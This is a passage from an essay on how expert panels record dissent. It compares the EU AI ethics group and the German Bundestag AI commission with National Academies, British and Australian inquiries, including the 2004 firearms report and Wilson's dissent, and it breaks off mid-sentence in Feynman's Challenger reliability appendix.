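Smuha gives a fairly good answer to the charge of ethics washing. The Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding ones should have complained to the Commission. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission had never promised not to add more. After the consultation, the group also set up a small legal team to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace law. In its second document, published in June 2019, the group called for the EU to explore binding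 rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting that second document, a task Pachl predicted would be difficult. Its call to look at binding rules on the same subjects suggests that the people who lost in April had regained some of what they wanted by June. They did this by helping to write the next majority text, without a dissent from the April document to build on.

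The gain didn't satisfy everyone. Two months after the Commission published its February 2020 white paper on AI policy, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, complained in a Tagesspiegel Background piece, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. They said many members were disappointed. By then the complaint was about how the Commission had used the group's advice, and no rule about dissents inside a report could have helped with that.

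Unease within the group about the checklist for developers at the end of the guidelines did lead to a change in the text. Members had wanted to try the checklist on real cases before releasing it, but the deadline was too tight, so they published it and invited organisations to test it. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the testing phase ran until 1 December 2019, with a survey and in-depth interviews, and the group presented a revised checklist in July 2020. The group attached no similar plan for resolving doubts to the footnote on long-term risk, although a superintelligence could not be piloted in this way.

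### The Bundestag's 71 special votes

The German commission, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, worked in a setting where open disagreement is normal. It split much of its work among six project groups, which covered the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Its members met 94 times in all over two years. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, a statement for the Social Democrats in parliament, Röspel (2020) wrote that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled.

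The report is about 800 pages long. According to Schröder and Röspel (2020), it contains the members' joint positions, 71 formal dissents (*Sondervoten*, or "special votes"), and six replies to those dissents.

The Germans had more reason and more opportunity to record dissent than the EU group did, so their dissents don't show that they disagreed more. Members of parliament routinely vote against each other in public, so a recorded dissent does them little harm, and it may help them by showing their voters and their party that they held out for something. A company employee or an academic on a Commission panel has less to gain from dissenting. The six German project groups also wrote separate parts with separate recommendations, which gave members many more occasions to object than a single short document would have.

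The total of 71 special votes is not enough to tell how closely they followed party lines. Party loyalty is an obvious explanation for so many, and the parties were organised within the commission. René Röspel, for example, was both the Social Democrats' lead member and the chair of a project group. The experts' votes are harder to explain this way, because they did not hold seats in parliament and were there for their knowledge or to represent an organisation.

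The report has 71 special votes but only six replies to them, and the small number of replies is more revealing than the number of votes. Even if each reply answered a different vote, at least 65 got no answer. For those, readers had only the objection and the text it objected to, and had to weigh the two themselves.

The commission had earlier used a much weaker form of dissent. The interim summary of its group on the economy, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), calls for more support for start-ups, ambitious projects and shared data. A footnote records that a minority of the group thought AI as such did not deserve funding, only the development and use of AI that serves the common good. The minority was disputing the framing of the main text, which covers how to promote AI rather than which AI to promote. Taking this view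 seriously would affect nearly every funding recommendation the group could make, but the footnote gives it one sentence, with no names and no argument.

The German commission avoided the EU group's long fight over human-level AI by treating it as a question of scope. Its report states that no existing system comes close to human abilities, that scientists dispute how close one could ever come, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. The commission therefore concentrated on systems already in use or realistic within a few years. This is clearer than the EU footnote because it gives a reason for leaving the subject out. It also closes the discussion more firmly, since a member can't easily dissent from a decision about scope.

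### A traffic light for the majority text

Lothar Schröder, one of the outside experts, had been on the national board of the services union ver.di. In November 2020, he and Röspel selected passages from the report for trade unionists because they thought its 800 pages were almost impossible to take in. They disclosed their criteria, which included Schröder's personal preferences.

Schröder added a table of 21 demands the union had made about AI, coloured by how far he thought the commission had taken up each one. He marked 15 green for agreement, four yellow for partial agreement and two red for none. The red ones were state support for employees who go part-time to retrain, and encouragement and protection for whistleblowers. The yellow ones included a legal right to lifelong training and a data protection law for employees.

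Unlike most dissents, the table shows how much the member agreed with. A reader of a page of objections may assume that the member disliked the whole report. Schröder's readers could see that he thought the union had got most of what it wanted, and where it had not. The colours are his own judgements, and he had an interest in showing his union that his two years on the commission had been worth it. The table also gives no reasons, so it doesn't explain why the commission left out whistleblowers.

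Another stated purpose of the selection was to give unions passages they could quote to influence legislators. This suggests that these two members thought the joint text carried more authority than the special votes. A legislator on the other side can easily dismiss a special vote because it has only the backing of whoever wrote it, whereas the joint text has the backing of a parliamentary commission.

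### Who gave reasons

In these cases, the reasons for dissent were mostly recorded when the person who objected did the writing. Metzinger explained in a few paragraphs what he thought was wrong with the term "trustworthy AI". The footnotes in the joint texts, in Brussels and in Berlin, stated the minority's view in a sentence and left out the reasons for it. One would expect this from joint drafting, because the majority has no wish to make the opposing case well, and the minority may accept a brief mention rather than have its view left out.

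The EU draft was also a joint text, but it presented the worried members' argument properly, perhaps because it was provisional. Members who disliked the passage could accept it in December because they would have another chance to remove it in March, and the notice above it made clear that they hadn't agreed to it. If so, a consultation draft can include more disagreement than a final report, and publishing it keeps the arguments available even when the final version omits them. Much of what is known about the dispute over long-term risk comes from that draft.

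But an objection published separately is easier to miss. Metzinger gave his reasons in a newspaper, where readers of the guidelines have little reason to look. The Bundestag's special votes are part of the official report, so its readers can find them if they read far enough.

Panels published dissenters' reasons more often than replies to them. The German report has six replies to 71 special votes. The EU group published a document that summarised the main points from its online consultation and explained how it had dealt with them, but its members published no such account of their own disagreements.

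## What became of dissents in National Academies reports?

In 2004, a US National Academies committee split over gun laws. Its report included both the dissent, by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, and the committee's reply. Neither the EU expert group nor the international AI safety reports gave readers both. Wilson made a claim about murder rates that other researchers could test, so later evidence can help judge who was right.

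### What the rules allow

The Academies set out their rule on dissent most fully in a booklet on report review that the EPA reprinted. Dissent is meant to be a rare last resort, and the committee should first address the disagreement openly in the main text. A member who still disagrees may write up to 5,000 words on the points in dispute and the case for the minority view. The dissent becomes an appendix, and the report's introduction and table of contents must refer to it.

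That is generous compared with the one page the Medicaid commission allowed, or the roughly 150 words of Ireland's notes in the interim AI safety report, but the rule does not require the summary to mention the dissent.

Outside reviewers read the dissent along with the rest of the draft. The dissenter gets the reviewers' comments but, unlike the committee, doesn't have to answer them in writing. This is a sensible compromise because it leaves reviewers little power to force changes in the dissent.

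The rule also bars a dissent from misrepresenting the majority's views, containing other inaccuracies or addressing issues outside the committee's statement of task. The chair of the Academies' Report Review Committee decides doubtful cases. A member who thinks the committee is answering the wrong questions therefore can't use a dissent to answer different ones. The economist on the invented electricity-grid panel would probably have had to publish his analysis elsewhere.

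The National Academies' public pages don't make it clear whether all of this still applies. The current review guidelines don't mention dissent, and they require all authors to approve the revised draft before its release. That doesn't rule out a dissent, because the older booklet had the same requirement. A National Academies web page archived in December 2016 still listed each member's right to issue a dissenting opinion.

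The Academies' internal guidance may still cover dissents. The booklets in the EPA's reprint mention separate guidelines for studies of risk, including how to handle minority opinions, but the Academies kept those guidelines on their intranet. They considered risk studies among the most difficult and potentially controversial, because agencies often have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. Committees on risk had to distinguish conclusions based on evidence from those based on informed judgement, and a dissenter might reasonably dispute either kind.

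The National Academies' current principles don't mention dissents. In them, however, the Academies promise not to remove or revise past reports, even if the science has moved on, except for minor factual corrections soon after publication. A published dissent therefore stays available with the text it disputes, along with any uncorrected mistakes in either.

### How rare are dissents?

The Academies' pages include no count of dissents. In *John Lott Responds* (January 2005), Volokh passed on a statement by the economist John Lott that only two of the last 236 reports, over ten years, had carried a dissent, which would be less than 1%.

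The number is doubtful. Lott gave no source, and he had a reason to make Wilson's dissent look remarkable, because Wilson had defended his research. The Academies also said in booklets from around that time that they produced 200 to 300 reports a year, so 236 reports would be about one year's output. Lott may have counted only one division or one type of report. Dissents were clearly uncommon, but his figure can't establish how often they occurred.

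### Do concealed handguns reduce murder?

Right-to-carry laws allow qualified adults to carry concealed handguns. By 2004, 34 states had passed one. Lott and David Mustard had argued in 1997 that these laws reduced violent crime, because criminals would worry that a victim might be armed. The opposite effect was also possible. The National Research Council's *Right-to-Carry Laws*, the disputed chapter of the 2004 report, points out that more criminals might arm themselves in response and that more arguments might end in shootings. (The Research Council is the part of the Academies that runs most of their studies.)

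Nobody can assign gun laws to states at random, so researchers compared crime rates in counties with and without the laws over many years. Lott's simpler model looks for a single shift in the crime rate after a state passes a law:

Y = α + βX + δ·LAW + γ + ε

Here Y is the logarithm of a county's crime rate in a given year, and α is the national pattern for that year. X is a set of control variables, such as income, age and arrest rates. LAW is 1 if the county has a right-to-carry law and 0 if it doesn't. The term γ covers lasting differences between counties, and ε covers everything else. The important number is δ, where a value of −0.05 means the law is associated with about 5% less crime.

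This model can miss a real effect. Suppose the national murder rate is flat, but one state's rate per 100,000 people rises from 5 to 6 to 7 in the three years before its law and falls from 7 to 6 to 5 in the three years after. The average is 6 in both periods, so δ is zero, even though the rate stopped rising and began to fall when the law took effect. Lott's other model therefore compares the trend before the law with the trend after it.

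The committee ran both models on data labelled 1977 to 2000. It also ran them without the control variables, keeping only the county and year adjustments. The table gives its estimates for four violent crimes, as reproduced in *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report* (Aneja, Donohue and Zhang, 2012).

| Crime | Single shift, with controls | Change in yearly trend, with controls | Single shift, no controls | Change in yearly trend, no controls |
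|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −8.3% | −2.0% | −2.0% (not significant) | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Rape | −0.2% (not significant) | −2.8% | +17.9% | −2.2% |
| Aggravated assault | +3.1% | −1.9% | +12.3% | −0.7% |
| Robbery | +3.6% | −2.6% | +20.0% | −0.9% |

With the controls, the laws seem to increase robbery in one model and reduce it in the other. The committee decided that it was impossible to draw strong conclusions about the laws' effects because small changes to the models changed the results, the results did not hold up well when the committee added more recent years, and some were imprecise.

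### Wilson's dissent and the committee's reply

Wilson accepted this for every crime except murder. Both of Lott's models with controls showed a statistically significant fall in murder, and Wilson argued that the committee's own analysis had therefore confirmed Lott's finding. NRA-ILA (2005), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, later quoted his statement that it was "hard for me to understand why these claims are called 'fragile.'"

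Wilson gave little weight to the estimates without controls. According to Lott, Wilson found them puzzling because they did not account for the social and demographic conditions or public policies that might affect crime. Wilson also questioned why the committee relied on evidence that a peer-reviewed journal would not have published. According to Aneja and colleagues, he set aside some studies that cast doubt on Lott's work because they were controversial. That was a weak reason, since Lott's own work was at least as controversial.

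The committee replied in the National Research Council's four-page *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent* (2005) that several published estimates for murder were positive and many were not significant. Since the published results contradicted each other, it argued, some had to be wrong, and Wilson had not explained how to tell which.

The committee denied that it had called the model without controls correct. It had used that model to show that any effect on murder appeared only after a researcher chose a set of controls, and no statistical test could identify the right set. This answers Wilson's complaint well. He was right that a model without controls is a poor guide to what a law does, but the committee was using it to examine how much Lott's result depended on his choice of controls.

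When the committee also counted only the first five years after each law, the trend for murder changed from a fall to a rise. One likely reason is that the evidence for later years came only from states that had adopted their laws early, such as Maine and Indiana. If murder fell in those states for other reasons, the fall could still appear in the model as an effect of the law.

Wilson disagreed mainly with a finding. He accepted the committee's question and used its data and regressions, but he and the other members also had different standards for evidence. Wilson was impressed that most estimates agreed in direction, while the others wanted a reason to reject the estimates that didn't. The committee conceded that he might be right about murder but maintained that the evidence did not support him.

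The reply also corrected Wilson's account of the five-year check. The committee wrote that he had mistaken a single trend for a set of yearly estimates and had wrongly thought those models left out the control variables. If the Academies' ban on inaccuracies in dissents already applied in 2004, reviewers either missed these errors or left the two sides to debate them. Without the printed reply, readers would have had to find these mistakes themselves.

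### Where readers would find the dissent

The committee mentioned the dissent and its own reply in one sentence in the opening pages of the chapter, immediately after its main conclusion. It named Wilson and cited the two appendices but didn't explain what he disagreed with.

The National Academies' press release, *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates* (2004), mentions the report's dissent only near the end. It gives the subject of the dissent, the effect of right-to-carry laws on homicide, but not Wilson's name or whether he thought the laws reduced or increased killings.

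The release also lists 15 committee members, so Wilson was alone against the other 14. Aneja and colleagues put the vote at 15 to one, probably because they counted the study director, a staff member.

### The error both sides missed

Aneja and colleagues later tried to reproduce the committee's numbers, which was difficult partly because the committee had misplaced the files that generated its estimates. They agreed with the majority that the evidence did not support Wilson, but also found that the committee had made his dissent possible by publishing flawed estimates.

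The most important flaw was in the standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is. Counties in the same state share a law and many of the same influences on crime, and each county's crime resembles its crime the year before. Fifty counties in one state therefore provide much weaker evidence than 50 independent experiments. Researchers usually correct for this by grouping related observations, but the committee wrote that the correction was unnecessary. When Aneja and colleagues tested the uncorrected method on randomised data, it produced false positives 22% to 73% of the time.

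The committee's estimate of an 8.3% fall in murder had a standard error of about one percentage point, so it looked very secure. According to Aneja and colleagues, none of the apparent reductions in crime would have been statistically significant with correct standard errors. For murder, that would require a standard error at least four times as large as the committee's.

They found other mistakes in the data, which Lott had supplied. The data gave the wrong starting year for the law in Philadelphia and Idaho. County identifiers were missing for 1999 and 2000, so the estimates labelled 1977 to 2000 stopped in 1998. Lott's model also used arrests per crime to help explain the number of crimes, which put the crime rate on both sides of the equation.

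Aneja and colleagues think the majority used Lott's data and methods so that his supporters would have less room to object if his conclusion failed. The approach worked for most crimes, but for murder it produced two significant results that Wilson could use in his dissent.

The Wilson case also shows that a printed reply can miss the strongest answer to a dissent. Wilson and the majority argued at length over which estimates to believe, but neither questioned the standard errors. The committee's reply was competent, but outside researchers found the strongest answer after publication.

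Their paper isn't neutral either. Donohue had criticised Lott's work for years, and the committee had cited one of his earlier studies against Wilson. The 2012 version was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and the authors admitted small data errors of their own in an earlier published version. Still, the point about related counties is standard statistics and doesn't depend on anyone's view of guns.

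### What later evidence showed

Later research has given Wilson's claim little support. When Aneja and colleagues limited their analysis to 1999 to 2010 to avoid the effects of the crack cocaine epidemic, their preferred model suggested that right-to-carry laws increased murder. They were cautious about this finding because other periods and models gave different results.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) went further, estimating that violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after a state adopted a right-to-carry law. Using state data up to 2014, they compared each state with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of states without the law whose combined past crime rates resembled those of the real state. Because the estimate covers all violent crime, it contradicts Lott's broader claim more directly than Wilson's claim about murder.

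Moody and Marvell dispute it. In a critique reported by NRA-ILA (2019), they argued that the method can't account for all the major causes of crime, and that the evidence doesn't show that the laws increase murder or violent crime. NRA-ILA added that fewer states are left for comparison as more adopt the laws. The lobby has an obvious interest in the answer, but the shortage of comparison states is a problem.

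Even if this critique is right, it gives Wilson's position little support. Failing to show that the laws increase murder does not show that they reduce it, and is closer to what the majority concluded in 2004. If Donohue and colleagues are right, the majority was too pessimistic about what research could eventually establish, and Wilson was probably wrong about the direction of the effect.

### Who used the dissent

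Lott and the gun lobby took up the dissent almost at once, and Lott put it first in his response to the report. He noted that Wilson had served on four Academies panels and had never dissented before, even from one that criticised research claiming that the death penalty deterred murder. Wilson's record is a fair reason to take his dissent seriously, but it doesn't show whether he read the statistics correctly.

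NRA-ILA quoted Wilson at length in March 2005. It mentioned the committee's reply, but reduced it to a repeated call for more study and left out the objections about controls and the five-year check. It then said the Research Council had found that gun control laws had not lowered crime. The committee had instead found the evidence too weak to support strong conclusions about most gun policies.

Wilson's dissent gave Lott's supporters a respected name inside the Academies to cite, but there is little sign that it changed policy. States continued to adopt right-to-carry laws after 2004, including Kansas and Nebraska, whose laws took effect in 2007, but 34 states already had them when the report came out. Legislators were using Lott's research long before Wilson endorsed it. A senator cited it in support of a federal bill in 1997, and Lott testified in several state legislatures.

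Wilson's dissent had a clearer effect on research. Aneja and colleagues organised much of their reassessment around whether his reading held up. They could do this because he had specified a crime, the direction of the effect and the estimates he relied on. The footnote on long-term AI risk in the EU guidelines reported only what "some" and "many others" believed, which gave later researchers nothing comparable to test.

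### Reaching the same conclusion for different reasons

Wilson wasn't the only member to publish his own views in the report. Joel Horowitz, an econometrician, supported the reply to Wilson and did not file a dissent, but he wrote a signed appendix that was more sceptical than the main text, *Statistical Issues in the Evaluation of the Effects of Right-to-Carry Laws* (Horowitz, 2005). He doubted that anyone could find the effect of these laws from this kind of data.

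According to Aneja and colleagues, Horowitz worried that states might pass the laws because crime was rising, in which case the models could get cause and effect backwards. States with the laws also differed from the others in politics and crime history, so an effect found in Florida might not predict much about New York. Researchers try to correct for such differences with control variables, but too many or too few can distort an estimate. Horowitz wrote that choosing the right set was "largely a matter of opinion".

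The rest of the majority thought only that existing studies couldn't settle the question, and they recommended a better research programme. The 14 members who rejected Wilson's conclusion therefore did not all have the same reasons. This matters to a government deciding whether to pay for more research, because if Horowitz is right, more data of the same kind would probably be of little use.

In *Minority Reports*, a philosophy of science paper, Dang (2023) argues that scientists without a consensus should publish a minority report alongside the majority's, because a majority report can hide conflicts between the reasons and lines of evidence behind it. The firearms report mostly supports her argument, but a minority report alone would not have been enough. Wilson's dissent revealed only his own disagreement with the majority, and readers needed Horowitz's appendix to see that the people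 who outvoted him also disagreed with one another.

A position similar to Horowitz's appeared in later Academies work. In 2012, the Research Council reviewed 30 years of studies on whether the death penalty deters murder and found them uninformative. Aneja and colleagues thought this very close to Horowitz's conclusion about gun laws. John Pepper, who co-edited the death penalty report, had been study director for the firearms committee, so he knew Horowitz's argument. But he may not have taken the idea from Horowitz, because both topics involve state laws and crime rates, and a careful statistician could see the same problem in each independently.

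### A dissent about a definition

An earlier dissent was less about evidence. In 1992, the Academies published *Responsible Science*, a report on research integrity, with a short dissent after the bibliography. The National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992) objected to the report's treatment of misconduct in science. Its signers did not think the government should intervene over mistakes, sloppiness, incompetence or disputes about authorship. They argued that the panel's failure to agree on a definition undermined one of the report's main aims, setting clear boundaries for misconduct.

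This is a dispute about framing. A wide definition of misconduct would expose many more scientists to investigation, and all the report's recommendations for handling allegations depend on that definition. The signers also thought the report put too little emphasis on giving institutions a regular way to respond to allegations. Ireland's complaints about the AI safety report were similarly about emphasis.

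The 1992 statement suggests that the Academies' later rule against going outside the study charge would still allow some disputes over framing. Defining misconduct was part of the panel's job, so members could challenge its definition. They would have had more trouble arguing that the Academies should have commissioned a study of something else.

Nobody could test the definition the way researchers tested Wilson's claim. Better data might show how often scientists are careless or fabricate results, but it wouldn't settle whether carelessness should count as misconduct. If a government adopted the minority's definition and found that it worked well, people who wanted a wider one might still judge the results differently.

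## When have minority reports from commissions of inquiry changed policy?

Commissions of inquiry usually report to a government that has to make a decision, so readers can compare a dissent with what the government did next. On long-term care for older people and on surrogacy, British governments ended up closer to the dissenters than to the majority, which counts against the common view that governments ignore minority reports. It is much harder to show that the dissents caused these outcomes.

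In the UK and other Commonwealth countries such as Australia, a royal commission is a temporary inquiry that the government sets up in the name of the Crown. Ministers choose the members and the questions, and can reject the recommendations. The Crown appoints members as individuals and they sign the report as individuals, so a member who can't accept the text can withhold a signature or sign something else, such as a reservation on one point, a note of dissent or a full separate report.

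### A rival programme that lost in 1909

The Poor Law was Britain's system of relief for destitute people, and since 1834 it had relied heavily on workhouses. A royal commission studied it from 1905 to 1909 and split. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Royal Commission on the Poor Laws published*, three members of the Charity Organisation Society, which promoted organised private charity, wrote the majority report. The socialist researcher Beatrice Webb was the main author of the minority report, which the clergyman Russell Wakefield, the trade unionist Francis Chandler and the Labour politician George Lansbury also signed.

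*The Minority report of the Poor law commission* (Wakefield, Chandler and colleagues, 1909) set out a complete alternative. One part proposed breaking up the Poor Law, and the other dealt with unemployment through the "public organisation of the labour market". Webb and her husband Sidney edited the two parts for separate publication that year, and a campaign group, the National Committee to Promote the Break-up of the Poor Law, printed an edition, so readers could get the minority's argument without buying the majority's. The Webbs were key figures in the group, according to *Welfare and social security*, LSE's guide to its archives.

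The minority report failed in the short term. The government accepted neither it nor the majority report, according to the Health Foundation, a British health charity. Instead, the government introduced insurance against poor health in 1911, and Poor Law institutions went on treating people who had no insurance.

Webb may have had more influence before the commission split. WorldHistory.us' *A Prophet Before Her Time*, a popular biography, claims that most commissioners wanted to tighten the Poor Law in 1905, and that by 1909 all of them considered the principles of 1834 obsolete. If so, the majority had already moved a long way towards her position. However, the commissioners had spent four years hearing evidence, which could have changed their minds without her help.

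Some writers make the larger claim that the minority report led to the British welfare state. William Beveridge's 1942 report on social insurance became its blueprint, but Gregory, in *Poverty from Workhouse to the Welfare State*, argues that Webb's report had laid the foundations. *Centenary of the Poor Law Minority Report* (2009), a partisan tribute from Progressive Britain, traces Beveridge's central idea, a "national minimum of civilised life", to Webb's report.

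Beveridge wrote that his report stemmed from "what all of us had imbibed from the Webbs", according to LSE, the London university that the couple helped to found and he later ran. He had known the Webbs for decades and could have absorbed their ideas in conversation as easily as from the minority report. LSE describes him as a researcher on that report, while the Health Foundation places him at the Board of Trade at the time and is more cautious about the link, attributing it to what "some argue".

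Beveridge built his plan on social insurance, which the government had chosen in 1911 instead of the proposals in either Poor Law report. The minority report probably helped to establish the aim of a national minimum, but it took 33 years for a government to take up that aim, and it did so through a different mechanism.

### The dissent a government wanted

The Royal Commission on Long Term Care, chaired by Lord Sutherland, reported in March 1999 on who should pay for older people's care. It proposed that taxpayers fund all personal care, such as help with bathing and eating, while people continued to contribute to their food and housing according to their means. Hansard (1999), the official record of the UK Parliament, gives the commission's estimate of the extra cost as £800 million to £1.2 billion a year.

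Two members, Joel Joffe, a lawyer who chaired the charity Oxfam, and David Lipsey, political editor of *The Economist*, signed a note of dissent. They argued that free personal care would cost taxpayers too much and that the government would do more good by spending the money on better services. The New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2000) put the cost of their alternative at £300 million and the cost of the majority's proposal at £1.1 billion.

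The dissenters agreed with most of the report but rejected its main and most expensive recommendation. Mary Marshall, a member of the majority, told HSJ, a magazine for health managers, that the commission's work was "remarkable in its near unanimity", pointing out that all the members agreed on the scale of the problem and the need for national standards.

The minister who presented the report to the House of Commons explained the dissenters' position alongside the majority's and listed the costs of several cheaper options, including £220 million a year for free nursing care in nursing homes. MPs therefore learned about the dissent at the same time as the report. By contrast, the interim AI safety report's own summary left out Ireland's notes.

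Scotland adopted free personal care, but England and Wales never did, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Royal Commission on Long-term Care for the Elderly published*. In October 2003, nine of the commissioners issued a public statement. When an MP asked about it, the health minister Stephen Ladyman replied that free personal care for everyone was not "the best use of limited resources" and that investing in other services would help older people more (Hansard, *Long Term Care*). Joffe and Lipsey had made nearly the same argument four years earlier. Lipsey repeated it in the House of Lords that December, describing a "stark choice" between free care for all and better care for those in real need (Hansard, 2003).

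A government that didn't want to spend another £1 billion a year would probably have refused without the note. Joffe and Lipsey gave ministers a respectable reason from inside the commission, which let them present their refusal as a better way to help older people. The best evidence that the note did not decide the matter is Scotland, where ministers had the same majority text and the same dissent but made the opposite choice.

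The dissent also kept the question open, which was a mixed result for people who needed care in the meantime. The Health Foundation credits the two positions with starting years of debate, up to and including the Dilnot Commission, a later inquiry into how to fund care in England.

### Three dissents in one report

The Warnock committee was a departmental inquiry, which a minister appoints without the Crown's involvement, but its members could dissent in the same way. The government set it up in 1982 to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) ends with three signed "expressions of dissent". The contents page lists them, footnotes at the disputed passages name the dissenters,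 and the philosopher Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee, discussed them in her covering letter.

The first dissent was about surrogacy. The majority wanted to make it a crime for anyone to run a surrogacy agency, even a non-profit one, or for a doctor to knowingly help establish a surrogate pregnancy. Wendy Greengross, a family doctor, and David Davies, who ran a charitable trust, agreed with banning commercial agencies but wanted a licensing authority to be able to approve non-profit ones, which would take couples only on referral from a consultant gynaecologist. They expected demand to continue whatever the law said, and worried that a ban would drive couples into private arrangements with no medical support or counselling.

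Greengross and Davies's three-page dissent is a good model of how to disagree. They listed the paragraphs they accepted as a fair summary, identified the three where they began to "part company" with their colleagues, and described what the law should do instead. They asked only that the door "be left slightly ajar" until people knew more.

The Surrogacy Arrangements Act 1985 banned commercial agencies and advertising but did not cover non-profit agencies. During the parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1985), an MP asked about charities that might set themselves up as surrogacy agencies, and Norman Fowler, the minister in charge, left the question for a later, broader bill. He was in a hurry because of the Baby Cotton case, in which a commercial agency had paid a British surrogate. More than 90% of the comments the government had received opposed commercial surrogacy.

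So the government legislated on the part of the majority's proposal that the dissenters also accepted. The dissent may have helped ministers see where agreement ended, but Fowler did not cite it in his opening speech, and ministers could have seen the same limit in the public response.

In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart proposed a scheme close to the one Greengross and Davies had wanted in their 1984 dissent. Non-profit organisations would oversee surrogacy agreements under the UK's fertility regulator (Law Commission, *Surrogacy laws to be overhauled under new reforms*). The 2023 plan goes further than the dissent because it would make the intended parents the legal parents from birth, whereas the dissenters had asked for some form of adoption. SurrogacyUK (2026), a non-profit organisation that lobbies for the change, attributes the review to campaigns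 by itself and others and does not mention the dissent.

The scheme still isn't law. A health minister wrote in April 2025 that the government could not prioritise it, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Government postpones surrogacy law reform*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics was still explaining the proposal to MPs in *Key Messages*, a briefing for a Commons debate in September 2026.

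Mary Warnock also changed her mind. In *The need for full reform of the law on surrogacy*, a 2016 foreword, she admitted that she had urged the majority position on the committee partly for sentimental reasons. Giving birth had moved her so deeply that she thought it wrong to ask anyone to give up the baby. Commercial agencies in the United States had also appalled her. She now thought the law protected surrogates too much and needed revision. Greengross and Davies had anticipated some of her later views, and she described the minority's argument fairly, but she attributed her change of mind to more relaxed attitudes to families and to the friendships that often form between surrogates and parents.

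### Embryo research and the vote that misled everyone

The other two Warnock dissents were about experiments on human embryos. The majority proposed allowing licensed research up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker wanted to ban it completely. They argued that it was wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also rejected the claim that a ban would stop progress in treating infertility. They wrote that surgeons had improved heart transplants without ever operating on a patient they intended to let die.

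Four other members, including Greengross, accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but objected to creating embryos for research. Together with the three who opposed all embryo research, they brought the number against creating embryos to seven of the sixteen members, so the recommendation to allow it passed by at most nine to seven. The four members' dissent is only one sentence long because it refers readers to three paragraphs in the main text where the committee had already set out their reasoning. The EU expert group's footnote on long-term AI risk was also brief, but the group had deleted the argument behind it.

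These splits affected procedure immediately. In October 1984 the government told the House of Lords that there would be no consensus on all the recommendations, and that the members themselves had divided over research and surrogacy. It gave this as the reason for public debate and consultation until the end of the year (Hansard, 1984). A unanimous report might have gone to Parliament sooner, though some consultation was likely anyway on a subject this controversial.

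In February 1985, Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research passed its second reading, the first full vote on a bill, by 238 to 66. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded that the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock compromise. But the bill ran into delaying tactics, which one of its supporters complained about in Hansard, and it never became law. In April 1990, MPs voted 366 to 195 against a ban, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page by the Christian Institute, a campaign group. The government took no side, and research up to fourteen days became lawful.

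The three members who wanted a ban therefore lost, despite a large early majority in the Commons. Their support may have been weaker than that majority suggested, since 304 MPs voted in 1985 and 561 in 1990. Scientists and patients also had five more years to make their case before the second vote. It is also unclear whether the dissent had much influence on the 1985 vote, because the public had already given the committee strong evidence against embryo research.

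Both votes were on whether to ban all research, and on that question the four members in the middle agreed with the majority. Neither vote let MPs allow research on leftover embryos but not on embryos made for research, even though that distinction had divided the committee almost evenly.

### When nobody is in the majority

An Australian royal commission on the abuse and neglect of people with disability published 222 recommendations in September 2023, but its six commissioners split evenly over special schools, one of its main subjects.

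Barbara Bennett, Rhonda Galbally and Alastair McEwin wanted to phase out special schools. They argued that segregated education contributes to "the devaluing of people with disability", which they considered a root cause of violence and abuse (quoted in the Goulburn Post). Their timetable was no new enrolments from 2031, no new placements from 2041 and no special schools by 2051 (The Educator, *Disability report challenges school segregation*). The other three commissioners wanted to keep the schools (The Conversation, *She is cared for and feels that she belongs*). The two groups also disagreed about whether separating people by disability always counts as segregation.

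Printing both positions was honest, and it spared the commissioners who wanted change from accepting a vague compromise. They included both commissioners with a disability, as ABC News' *If special schools close, students with disability need more inclusive mainstream education* (2023) noted, and a joint text would probably have hidden this. But *Include, don't segregate, people with disability*, a commentary by the Grattan Institute think tank, called it "bewildering" that no hearing had focused on special schools. More evidence might not have produced agreement, but it would have given governments more to work from than an even split.

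Three members of Australia's Disability Royal Commission recommended phasing out special schools, and the other three made a rival recommendation. The federal and state governments "noted" both, which committed them to nothing. The Australian Department of Health's *Disability Royal Commission Progress Report 2025* (2025) lists no further progress. An even split looks fair to both sides, but if a government does nothing, the side that prefers the existing arrangement gets most of what it wants. Governments might also have avoided acting on a unanimous call to close the schools, but the tie made that easier.

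### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

In 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the US presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and he wrote a signed appendix on the shuttle's reliability. The appendix is closer to Joel Horowitz's statistical appendix in the firearms report than to a dissent, although Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* treats it as one. Feynman referred readers to the commission's account of how NASA had certified flights, and asked whether the weaknesses behind the accident also affected other parts of the shuttle.

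Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* begins with a disagreement inside NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He then tested the managers' figure against what had happened to real rockets and engines. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, which gives

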